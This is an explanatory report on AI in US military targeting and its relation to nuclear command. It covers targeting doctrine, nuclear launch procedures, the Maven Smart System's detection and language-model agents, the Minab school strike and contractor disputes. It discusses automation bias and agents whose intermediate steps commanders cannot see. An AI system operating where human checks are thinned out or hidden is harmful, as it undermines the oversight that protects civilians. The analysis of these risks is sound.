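# AI in military command and surveillance systems and its separation from nuclear command

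## What conventional and nuclear command systems do

Command and control (C2) is the authority, procedures and equipment through which commanders direct forces. Commanders get much of their knowledge from intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the collection and analysis of information about an adversary or area using satellites, aircraft, drones, radars and intercepted signals. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) in both. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) set up Project Maven in 2017 to apply computer vision to surveillance footage. AI also helps military staffs choose targets, draft plans and connect sensors to weapons. Most of these tools are decision-support systems, meaning software that sorts information, makes assessments or proposes options for a person who then decides.

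The rules about who may order the use of nuclear weapons are much stricter than those for conventional weapons, and most governments that have nuclear weapons say that humans will continue to make that decision. But their conventional and nuclear forces share satellites, aircraft, headquarters and intelligence, so AI meant for conventional war might influence a nuclear decision even if nobody installs it in a nuclear system. How likely this is depends on how conventional and nuclear command work in practice. This section focuses on US procedures because the United States has published the most about both.

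### A conventional strike

Suppose an adversary has hidden a truck-mounted missile launcher in a war zone. The Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), a manual of US targeting doctrine, describes how US forces would respond, starting with work done well before anyone sees the truck. The joint force commander, who directs the forces of all the services in the operation, sets objectives, priorities and restrictions. Staff study the adversary's missile force as a system and build files on its launchers, depots and radars. They keep one list of targets and another of places that nobody may strike. Because a depot stays in place, planners can match a weapon to it in advance and add the depot to a ranked list for the commander's approval. The manual calls this deliberate targeting.

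Because the launcher moves, it requires dynamic targeting, usually within the current 24-hour period. Dynamic targeting has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

In the find step, a sensor picks up something that might be a launcher, and analysts decide whether to pursue it, pass it to the slower process, keep looking, or discard it. In the fix step, they point other sensors at the spot and combine the data until they have identified the object, located it precisely enough for a weapon, and estimated how long it will stay exposed. They then track it, and if they lose it, they have to fix it again and perhaps find it again.

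The decision to attack comes in the target step. Staff first check that attacking the launcher would meet the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. They select a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and civilian property, make sure that no friendly forces are in the way, and present options. A commander with the necessary authority approves one. In the engage step, the order goes to an aircraft crew, for example, who must receive and understand it. Checks on the object's identity continue up to and during the attack. The assess step begins with an initial look at the damage, which normally doesn't provide enough information to justify a second attack unless the first is confirmed to have missed. A fuller assessment follows.

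Decision support can be used at any of these steps. According to the manual, finding, fixing, tracking and assessing depend mostly on ISR, while targeting and engaging take more labour and more decisions. Image recognition therefore suits the steps that depend on ISR, and software that pairs weapons with targets suits targeting and engaging. The Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir that grew out of Project Maven, covers several steps.

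The commander's approval comes fourth in the sequence. By then other people, or their software, have already decided where to look and what the object is, so if someone mistakes a lorry for a launcher in the fix step, the commander sees it as an identified launcher. Later checks may catch the mistake, but there is less time for them when the target is fleeting. According to the manual, staff may describe such targets in less detail than planned ones. The manual also allows a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons to complete the first five steps with a much shorter approval process.

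### From missile warning to a launch order

In the United States, only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, military leaders advise the president and may question whether an order is lawful, but the president does not need anyone's agreement. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that the chairman is part of the "chain of communication" for a launch but not the chain of command.

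The best-documented case is a missile attack on the United States itself. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rockets within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom then follow the missiles in mid-flight, according to Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, divides the handling of these signals into four steps:

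1. Surveillance: sensors detect, identify and report events in the air and in space.
2. Correlation: staff and computers combine the reports with each other and with intelligence about hostile activity.
3. Warning: operators compare automated displays with what the sensor sites tell them by voice, to establish whether the data are valid.
4. Assessment: the commander of North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters, judges how likely it is that an attack on North America is under way.

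The assessment relies on dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming a missile warning with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. An infrared satellite detects heat, and a radar detects the echo of its own radio pulses. Sunlight on high cloud might look like a rocket plume to the satellite, but it returns no radar echo, and a fault at a radar station produces no heat for the satellite to detect. A false alarm in one will therefore usually lack support from the other. However, the radars can detect a missile only some way into its flight, so confirmation uses up minutes. Agreement between the two sensors also establishes only that missiles are flying, and a president would want to know why someone launched them.

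If the warning holds up, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other military leaders, who describe the attack and explain the options. An aide who stays close to the president carries the "football", a case that reportedly contains a book of prepared war plans. The president can choose one of these plans or, if there is time, ask for an alternative from Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for US strategic deterrence. To order a strike, the president reads out identifying codes from a card and gives the order to the Pentagon and STRATCOM, which carry it out.

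The order travels as an emergency action message to missile crews, bombers and submarines. Submarines are the hardest to reach, because seawater blocks most radio waves. Very-low-frequency transmitters at about ten sites around the world send signals that a submarine can receive without surfacing (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*). If an attack has destroyed ground stations, the Navy's E-6B aircraft can relay the message instead. The aircraft's crew can also launch land-based missiles.

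A long-range missile from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the US coast in about half that. Warning, assessment and launch procedures take up part of that time, and some analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide. But this deadline applies only if the president wants to launch before the incoming warheads damage US missiles or the command system. The president could also wait, because bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis and submarines at sea would probably survive.

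Critics and defenders have long disagreed about whether the United States should keep the option of prompt launch. Critics point out that the country received several false warnings of attack during the Cold War, and that a president who could not launch quickly would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that a president is already free to wait, that advisers would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack, and that being able either to launch promptly or to wait strengthens deterrence. The defenders are right that nothing forces a quick decision, but it is less certain how a president with ten minutes left would use that freedom.

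A nuclear war might also grow out of a conventional one, and the United States has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) notes that leaders in such cases could have days or weeks to decide. They would also have been reading intelligence throughout the conventional war, so it would have more chance to shape their beliefs about the adversary.

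### Authority, means and the five functions

In the United States, nuclear command and control (NC2) is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear weapon operations. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people through which the president exercises that authority. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably. Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, distinguishes them by calling NC2 the ways and NC3 the means. For example, the president's choice of an option is part of NC2, while the satellite that detected the launch and the aircraft that relayed the order are part of NC3.

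US doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions. Shanahan lists them under NC2 and the Pentagon's handbook lists them under NC3. The difference matters little in practice because the equipment exists to perform these functions.

| Function | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying and maintaining nuclear forces | Keeping an airborne command post ready to take off within minutes |
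| Planning | Developing and changing plans for the use of nuclear weapons | Choosing a weapon and an aimpoint for a missile silo |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting and assessing information on forces, possible targets and world events | Detecting a missile launch by satellite |
| Decision-making | Assessing, reviewing and consulting when leaders consider nuclear use | Holding the president's emergency conference |
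| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to use, stop using, destroy or disable weapons | Sending an authenticated order to a submarine |

Planning, the least visible of the five, includes calculating how likely a weapon is to do the required damage. The handbook defines the probability that a weapon arrives as the product of three others: that it works, that it survives an enemy strike before launch, and that it gets through the enemy's defences. Multiplying the result by the probability that a weapon which arrives will do the required damage gives the "damage expectancy". With invented values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 for the first three, the probability of arrival is about 0.65, and a 0.9 chance of sufficient damage on arrival gives a damage expectancy of about 0.58. A second weapon would raise it to about 0.83, provided that the two succeed or fail independently. Planners sometimes assign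 weapons from different kinds of launcher to one target for a similar reason. Some of these inputs are intelligence estimates. To estimate the chance of getting through air defences, planners need to know where those defences are and how well they work, as do planners of conventional air campaigns.

Decision-making and force direction, as most people think of them, happen in a crisis, while planning, monitoring and force management go on every day. Cortino and Murphy expect all five functions to blur together in an emergency, as leaders and operators work under time pressure and try to reconcile conflicting information.

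### Why nuclear systems must work during an attack

A conventional headquarters that loses contact with its forces may lose a battle. If an attacker could cut the president off from US nuclear forces, it might hope to escape retaliation, and the forces would deter very little. US policy therefore requires NC3 to operate during and after an attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the subject. In July 2024, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, who oversaw nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, said the president must be able to reach a junior officer in a missile field in single-digit minutes, wherever the president is and whatever the threat (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Can JADC2 Help the Air Force Build a New Nuclear Command*).

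Engineers who design nuclear command systems have to allow for the effects of nuclear explosions, especially the electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can interrupt or destroy electronics. The Pentagon expects some of its communications to keep working and others to drop out for minutes to hours, so the architecture includes backups. If the command centres in the Pentagon and at STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska are both lost, control can pass to aircraft. By some estimates the architecture has about 250 systems, and the Congressional Budget Office projected that sustaining and modernising it would cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034. Outside experts still question how much of it would survive.

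Officials describe the requirement for nuclear command as "always/never". The system must always carry out a launch that the president orders and never allow one that the president has not ordered. These two goals conflict. A system that makes it easier to launch after the loss of a headquarters must also guard against a mistaken launch, and someone has to protect every added route for sending orders.

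### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

In military AI, three phrases describe a person's role in an automated process. A human is in the loop if an action cannot proceed until a person authorises it. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself but a person supervises it and can step in to stop it. Under full automation, or "human out of the loop", the system acts without human authorisation or supervision.

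The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons summarises a Pentagon directive that applies the same distinctions to weapons. If an operator selects the missile launcher and fires a missile at it, the operator is in the loop, even if the missile guides itself to the target. If the weapon system selects and attacks the launcher while an operator watches and can halt it, the operator is on the loop. A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. US policy does not prohibit such weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What counts as "appropriate" depends on the circumstances.

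If the person does nothing, whether through hesitation, distraction or a broken radio link, a weapon with a human in the loop does not fire, while one with a human on the loop does. Neither term describes how much the person knows. An operator who approves every target that a screen proposes is in the loop but may be adding very little. This danger is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Shanahan expects the time pressure and stress of a crisis to make it worse.

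Nuclear command is at the cautious end of this range. Gebara expected that it would always have a human in the loop and much less automation than conventional command. The directive's categories, however, concern selecting and engaging targets. They fit the launch order well enough but fit the hours of monitoring and assessment before it less well, because software can filter or rank information at many points in those hours without doing anything that looks like an action for a person to authorise.

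### How separate the two systems used to be

The United States developed its nuclear command system piecemeal. In 1955 it and Canada began building the Distant Early Warning Line, 57 radar stations around the Arctic Circle that watched for Soviet bombers. The line was finished in 1957, but its radars could not detect missiles, and by that year the Soviet Union had a missile that could reach the United States. The Air Force completed a separate set of missile-warning radars in 1961 and added warning satellites in the 1970s. Communications also developed piecemeal. President Eisenhower created an emergency network for nuclear forces in 1958, but the Air Force and the Navy later built incompatible systems that could reach only their own forces, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*.

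Gebara recalled that, for a new lieutenant at the time, nuclear forces had a "completely separate NC3 system" from conventional ones. The Pentagon would put a very expensive satellite into a high orbit and stop thinking about it, because no one could attack it there. "Completely" is probably an overstatement, since even in the 1950s one of the first computer networks connected early warning with the centres that directed fighter aircraft against bombers. The separation that did exist seems to have come largely from services buying their own equipment, and there is little sign of a general plan to keep nuclear command isolated.

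Adversaries can now threaten satellites in high orbits. Gebara's answer was to give messages more ways to get through, drawing on the Pentagon's existing work on Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), its effort to link the sensors, commanders and weapons of all services and allies. Saltini and colleagues quote a 2015 assessment by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, as finding that some NC3 systems were specific to the nuclear mission but most already supported conventional missions as well.

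## How the Maven Smart System turns surveillance data into targets and plans

The Pentagon developed the Maven Smart System (MSS) for conventional operations, and it is now the main software US forces use to apply AI to intelligence, targeting and planning. Project Maven's early users viewed its detections in whatever software they already used to watch drone footage. In 2018 Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, started working with Palantir, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and others on a platform made for Maven. Palantir's prototype largely won out, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security. "Maven" still refers to a wider programme that produces image-recognition models, among other things, and MSS is the platform where people see those models' output and act on it.

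The fullest public account of the platform is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a recent book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Much of this material comes from the people who make or buy the software, so the paper is a better guide to what the system is designed to do than to how well it works.

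### Bringing the data together

In 2024, the MSS deployment at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The sources can include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Many sensors have their own data formats, so analysts used to consult several unconnected systems and sometimes worked from printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor estimated that they spent 97% of their time assembling the data and 3% analysing it.

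MSS shows data from its sources on one map. Suppose a radar picks up a vehicle in a valley where an aircraft has intercepted military radio traffic. An analyst looking for a missile launcher can see both reports at once and check whether a drone has filmed the same spot. The platform can also restrict what each user sees by role and security clearance. According to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army developed the system, this helped officers from NATO countries take part in a 2023 exercise.

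People decide which sources to connect and how often to update them. Their mistakes are hard to notice later, because old records can look as clear as new ones on a map and records from unconnected databases don't appear at all. Two reports that seem to confirm each other may also come from the same original source. Getting data is a problem even for routine work. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published Probasco's study, later examined how similar software might help with resupplying ammunition and planning daily air missions. It concluded that the main obstacle was access to data, much of which individual units kept in slides and spreadsheets.

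### Detecting objects in images

A satellite company's chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a day of the company's imagery. The Pentagon collects far more, and some of its drone footage from Iraq and Afghanistan went unwatched. Without machine detection, nobody would look at many of these images.

Developers train a computer-vision model on images in which people have labelled objects such as lorries, aircraft and launchers. A typical model then marks the regions of a new image that resemble one of these categories and gives each a score. If the score passes a threshold, the software flags the object, and MSS shows it inside a yellow box on the user's screen. Somebody has to choose the threshold, and a lower one catches more of the launchers but also produces more false alarms.

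Image-recognition models tend to do worst on images unlike their training images. Probasco reports that soldiers in the Army's exercises noticed an algorithm's performance fall as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. An adversary can also reduce performance deliberately. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged.

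The publicly cited accuracy figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data in that report showed that human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* attributes the drop below 30% to desert terrain, where the weather can change a landscape abruptly. The figures are at least two years old, and the models may have improved since. It is also unclear whether the 60% is the share of real objects that Maven found or the share of its labels that were right, and the two can differ greatly.

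### What the reviewers have to do

Human analysts remain responsible for reviewing the labels, and MSS lets them confirm or reject a detection on screen. The difficulty of this review depends heavily on how rare the target is.

In a hypothetical example, sensors record 1,000,000 objects in a region, 200 of which are missile launchers. A detector finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. These figures are more favorable to the detector than the published ones. It correctly flags 180 launchers, misses 20, and wrongly flags about 1,000 of the other 999,800 objects. The reviewers therefore receive about 1,180 flags, of which about 15% are correct.

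The detector still saves the reviewers a lot of time. Checking 1,180 flags at a minute each takes about 20 hours, whereas checking a million objects would take nearly 17,000. But most of the flags are false, so the quality of the final list depends on the reviewers. The table below assumes that they accept all 180 real launchers and varies only how many of the false flags they catch.

| Share of false flags that reviewers reject | False targets left on the list | Share of the list that is right |
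|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 15% |
| 80% | 200 | 47% |
| 95% | 50 | 78% |
| 99% | 10 | 95% |

Rejecting 99% is hard because the model has already filtered out the objects that look nothing like a launcher, so the false flags are disproportionately the confusing ones. A decoy that fools the model may also fool a person looking at the same picture. Reviewers may also be short of time. Probasco reports that Army leaders want units to be able to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

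Other intelligence can improve the odds that a flag is correct. If analysts know where the missile bases are, they can search only the 10,000 objects near them, which in this example include 150 of the launchers. The same detector would then produce 135 true flags and about 10 false ones, so 93% would be correct. This supports combining data sources, although the analysts would miss all 50 launchers hidden elsewhere and 15 near the bases. A second type of sensor also helps, as it does in missile warning.

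The example also shows why a single accuracy figure is of little use for judging a detector. The detector in the example correctly classifies 99.9% of the million objects, but one that never flagged anything would correctly classify 99.98% and would find no launchers.

### From a confirmed object to a strike

Once analysts have confirmed the launcher, MSS sends any request to attack it through the chain of command for approval, in a digital version of the process that Army doctrine already required. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can also use MSS to list targets of a given kind, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Identifying a launcher does not settle the legal and civilian-harm checks, which people must still carry out. A ranking can also mislead, since it reflects somebody's earlier judgement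 about what matters, and staff in a hurry may never reach a target near the bottom whose evidence is doubtful.

The platform then helps to choose a weapon. It lists the aircraft and other forces that could make the strike, and an algorithm ranks them by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. A drone might be able to attack the launcher in eight minutes and a fighter with a larger bomb in fifteen. A person picks one, and may have a good reason to reject the top suggestion, such as the drone being the only one watching a different road. The ranking depends on the data in the system, so an outdated fuel figure will produce a bad recommendation. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) worry more broadly that the way decision-support systems frame a choice can discourage people from considering it carefully.

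The user can order the strike from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to involve eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. That was slow, and Probasco describes the manual process as full of opportunities for error. But the handovers probably also helped catch mistakes, because each one put the target in front of another person who might notice something odd. A unit that removes the handovers needs to replace some of those checks. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, says that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot and when.

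After the strike, drones or satellites observe the damage, and staff record their assessment in MSS. According to Klare, the system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. If an analyst wrongly records the launcher as destroyed, it drops off the list and can fire later. If the analyst wrongly records it as intact, another crew may risk their lives to attack wreckage. Damage assessment may also miss an earlier mistake, because if the "launcher" was a lorry, a picture of a burnt-out vehicle still looks like success. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, whoever or whatever made the decision.

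### What language models add

Computer vision labels objects in images. Large language models, trained on huge amounts of text and code, let users ask the platform questions in ordinary English and work with its documents. Palantir connects these models to MSS through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Anthropic's Claude was the first model used this way. In 2026, a dispute over its terms of use led the Pentagon to order its removal.

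Palantir's documents describe several tools. Maven Threads answers questions about documents that users upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organisation's information and software tools. Maven Logic lets staff who can't program build and test functions that use a language model. Another feature searches a library of disclosure policies to help officials decide which intelligence they may share with allies, a slow process.

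Sean Batir, a former Maven chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, told Manson that language models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections. They can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop courses of action. For example, an analyst might ask which launchers have moved between two depots in the past week, get a list with a short summary, and then ask for three ways to stop the movement. Palantir showed a similar sequence in a 2023 demonstration of planned features.

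A person asks the question, checks the answer and decides what to do with it. Checking a summary can be harder than checking an image. An analyst can compare a yellow box with the picture underneath it in seconds, but verifying a summary of 40 reports requires reading them, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. The model may state something that none of the reports contains, or leave out the one sentence that matters. It can also build on earlier errors. If nobody has reviewed the flags from the example above, 85% of the "launchers" in the data are something else, and a pattern in their movements may mostly reflect the movements of lorries.

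Agents add risk because they carry out several steps in a row. In March 2026 Palantir described detections from another company's AI passing into MSS, where agents analysed them and, in one case, recommended what to do next. In June, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reported continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents. If an agent finds the data, interprets it and drafts the options, a commander who reviews only the options cannot catch a mistake in the first two steps unless the software shows those steps.

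### How much faster it is

The best-known evidence comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed MSS with at least 21 companies. Participants practised finding, choosing and attacking targets, beginning with simulations and ending with live fire at practice targets. Developers revised the software in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and was reputed to be the most efficient in US military history.

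That would be a hundredfold saving in staff, but the comparison has weaknesses. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The team studied how the Army built the software and withheld details of how the system operates, so the study doesn't give the number of targets or the error rates behind the comparison. An exercise also differs from a war, in which the enemy hides, jams signals and shoots back. CSIS and CSET both repeat the figure, but it is a single observation. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led the Corps's work on MSS, has since given a more modest figure for a different task. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet citing *The Economist*, he said the system let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the people.

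An anonymous NGA official told Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models make it another five times faster. Together these would make targeting 50 times faster, but CSIS, which reports both numbers, doesn't describe a test of either.

In February 2024 CENTCOM said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify targets for strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, calls this the first such public statement by the US military about particular strikes. In the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of MSS. CSIS describes this as ten times what was possible before the system existed. US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the White House counted more than 13,000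 over the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

Officials credit MSS with much of this pace, and a staff working from printouts probably couldn't have kept it up. But the totals also depend on how many aircraft and missiles were available and on preparation before the war, so they don't measure the software's contribution alone. CENTCOM maintains a target list that the United States has compiled over decades, and much of the first day's work may have been assigning weapons to sites that analysts had chosen long before. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed.

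A count of targets also doesn't show whether the strikes hit the right things or achieved much. By July Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking US forces and the few tankers that risked crossing the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

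### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Iranian officials say that more than 175 children and teachers died. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that an initial US military inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible. President Trump has said he doesn't think it was a US strike. As of 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation, so there is no published official finding on what part MSS played.

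Most of the reporting suggests that the officials who prepared the target used out-of-date intelligence. The school occupied a building that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign to explain how this could happen. The base was probably a deliberate target, chosen in advance and subject to review by military lawyers, who would have removed it if anyone had identified the school. Human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who didn't compare them with older images had little reason for doubt. Reviewers could have asked for a computer-vision comparison, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

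Other accounts give AI a larger role. Klare writes that a preliminary CENTCOM assessment found the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Klare also quotes officials who thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. O'Connor cites media reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. According to The Decoder, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report, an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but no one acted on the note and the relevant systems were not connected.

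If that last account is right, the cause was human, but the reviewers also lacked what MSS is meant to provide, a single picture built from all the available data. A better-connected system might have shown them the analyst's note, while speeding up the system without closing its gaps would only have moved the school to the front of the queue sooner. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes the related argument that the important question is how AI amplifies existing failures in targeting, and that asking only whether an algorithm mistook a school for a military site is too narrow. The wider question is more useful here because the published evidence neither clears the software nor shows that it caused the error.

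### Who uses it now

*Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that in May 2024 the Pentagon planned to extend MSS to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a particular function. A year later it reportedly had more than 20,000 users. According to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that the number had risen from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands. NATO allies also use it.

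Many of these people are not involved in choosing targets. MSS now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), and Mazol's figure doesn't separate officers who approve strikes from those who track spare parts.

Maven's output also reaches people who do not use the system. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA, said in 2025 that the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with it. Newswav reports that Maven is available to every US service and combatant command, which would include STRATCOM, but this does not show that anyone there uses it for nuclear work.

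## The contractors and the terms on which they supply AI

Palantir builds the Maven Smart System (MSS), but a strike planned with it depends on products from many other companies. In the earlier example of a hidden missile launcher, a satellite company such as Maxar might sell the first image. General Atomics might have built the drone that follows the launcher, and RTX the missile that destroys it. Amazon or Microsoft might run the servers, and a developer such as OpenAI might supply the language model that answers an analyst's questions. As the software integrator, Palantir connects these products and builds the interface through which people use them.

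The Pentagon doesn't always deal directly with the companies further down this chain. Anthropic's model Claude came into MSS through a partnership that Palantir announced in November 2024, according to CSIS. The companies that passed Claude on to the Pentagon had to accept Anthropic's usage policy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this policy as purely contractual. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

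### From Google to Palantir

Google was an early technology partner in Project Maven. In 2018 several thousand of its employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and some resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew its contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Palantir replaced Google shortly afterwards and has been the project's main industry partner since.

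The protest changed Google's conduct for several years, but it seems to have done little to limit the Pentagon, because another company wanted the work. Google removed the pledge about weapons from its principles in February 2025. In 2026 it agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

### What the contracts are worth

The Pentagon signed a five-year Maven contract with Palantir in May 2024, capped at $480 million. A year later it raised the cap to nearly $1.3 billion, and officials said they expected demand to grow, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*. In August 2025 the Army announced a much larger agreement combining 75 existing contracts and subcontracts for Palantir software and data services.

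| Agreement or request | Date | Amount | What the amount covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's Maven contract | May 2024 | $480 million | Ceiling for five years |
| The same contract, enlarged | May 2025 | Nearly $1.3 billion | Ceiling through 2029 |
| Army enterprise agreement | August 2025 | Up to $10 billion | Ceiling for up to ten years, for Palantir products in general |
| Pentagon budget request | Fiscal 2027 | $2.3 billion | MSS and the Joint Fires Network together |
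| Poland's contract | November 2026 | $300 million | Five years of MSS |

Adding up these figures would be a mistake. A ceiling is the most that an agency may order, so Palantir may have received less. The Army agreement also covers far more than targeting software. The budget request covers the Joint Fires Network, a separate battle management platform, as well as Maven, and CSIS gives no figure for Maven alone.

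On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that MSS become a program of record, a formally approved acquisition programme with its own place in the defence budget. The order set a deadline of the end of September and moved responsibility for MSS from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, told DefenseScoop that program-of-record status is as permanent a position as a programme can have in the Pentagon.

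Emelia Probasco, who studied the Army's exercises, saw a bureaucratic reason for the change, since the services tend not to organise training and maintenance for a system until it becomes a program of record. But she thought Maven had grown so quickly because it had little structure, and that the new status might stifle the innovation that made it popular. The purpose of the money is also in some doubt. Feinberg justified the decision by citing MSS's importance to the wider CJADC2 effort, but according to CSIS, federal auditors found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide CJADC2 and had yet to track its progress towards specific goals.

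### Sales to allies

NATO bought its own version of MSS in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters responsible for the alliance's military operations. NATO took six months to go from defining the requirement to buying the system, which is very fast for the alliance. It didn't publish the price.

Britain announced a broader partnership with Palantir in September 2025. The company said it would invest up to £1.5 billion in the country, and the two sides agreed to look for military work worth up to £750 million over five years, including planning and targeting. The Ministry of Defence then awarded Palantir a contract of about £240 million without a competition.

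Poland signed its contract with Palantir in late November 2026, at an average of $60 million a year (Warsaw Business Journal's *Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir* (2026)). The Polish version will be called Saturn and is the first concrete result of talks that began in 2023, according to Jones (2026) in *Poland strikes deal with US tech firm for military AI tool*. The purchase comes as other Europeans look for ways to depend less on US defence technology (Udinmwen (2026), *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*).

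Allies that use the same software as US forces can share a picture of the battlefield with them more easily. They also become more exposed to decisions by the US government, which can restrict military exports and put strong pressure on the companies involved, as it did with Anthropic in 2026.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work that had fewer restrictions than the public version. The terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic to support work up to Top Secret, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time the terms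 prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for AI tools. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, which left little room for a compromise.

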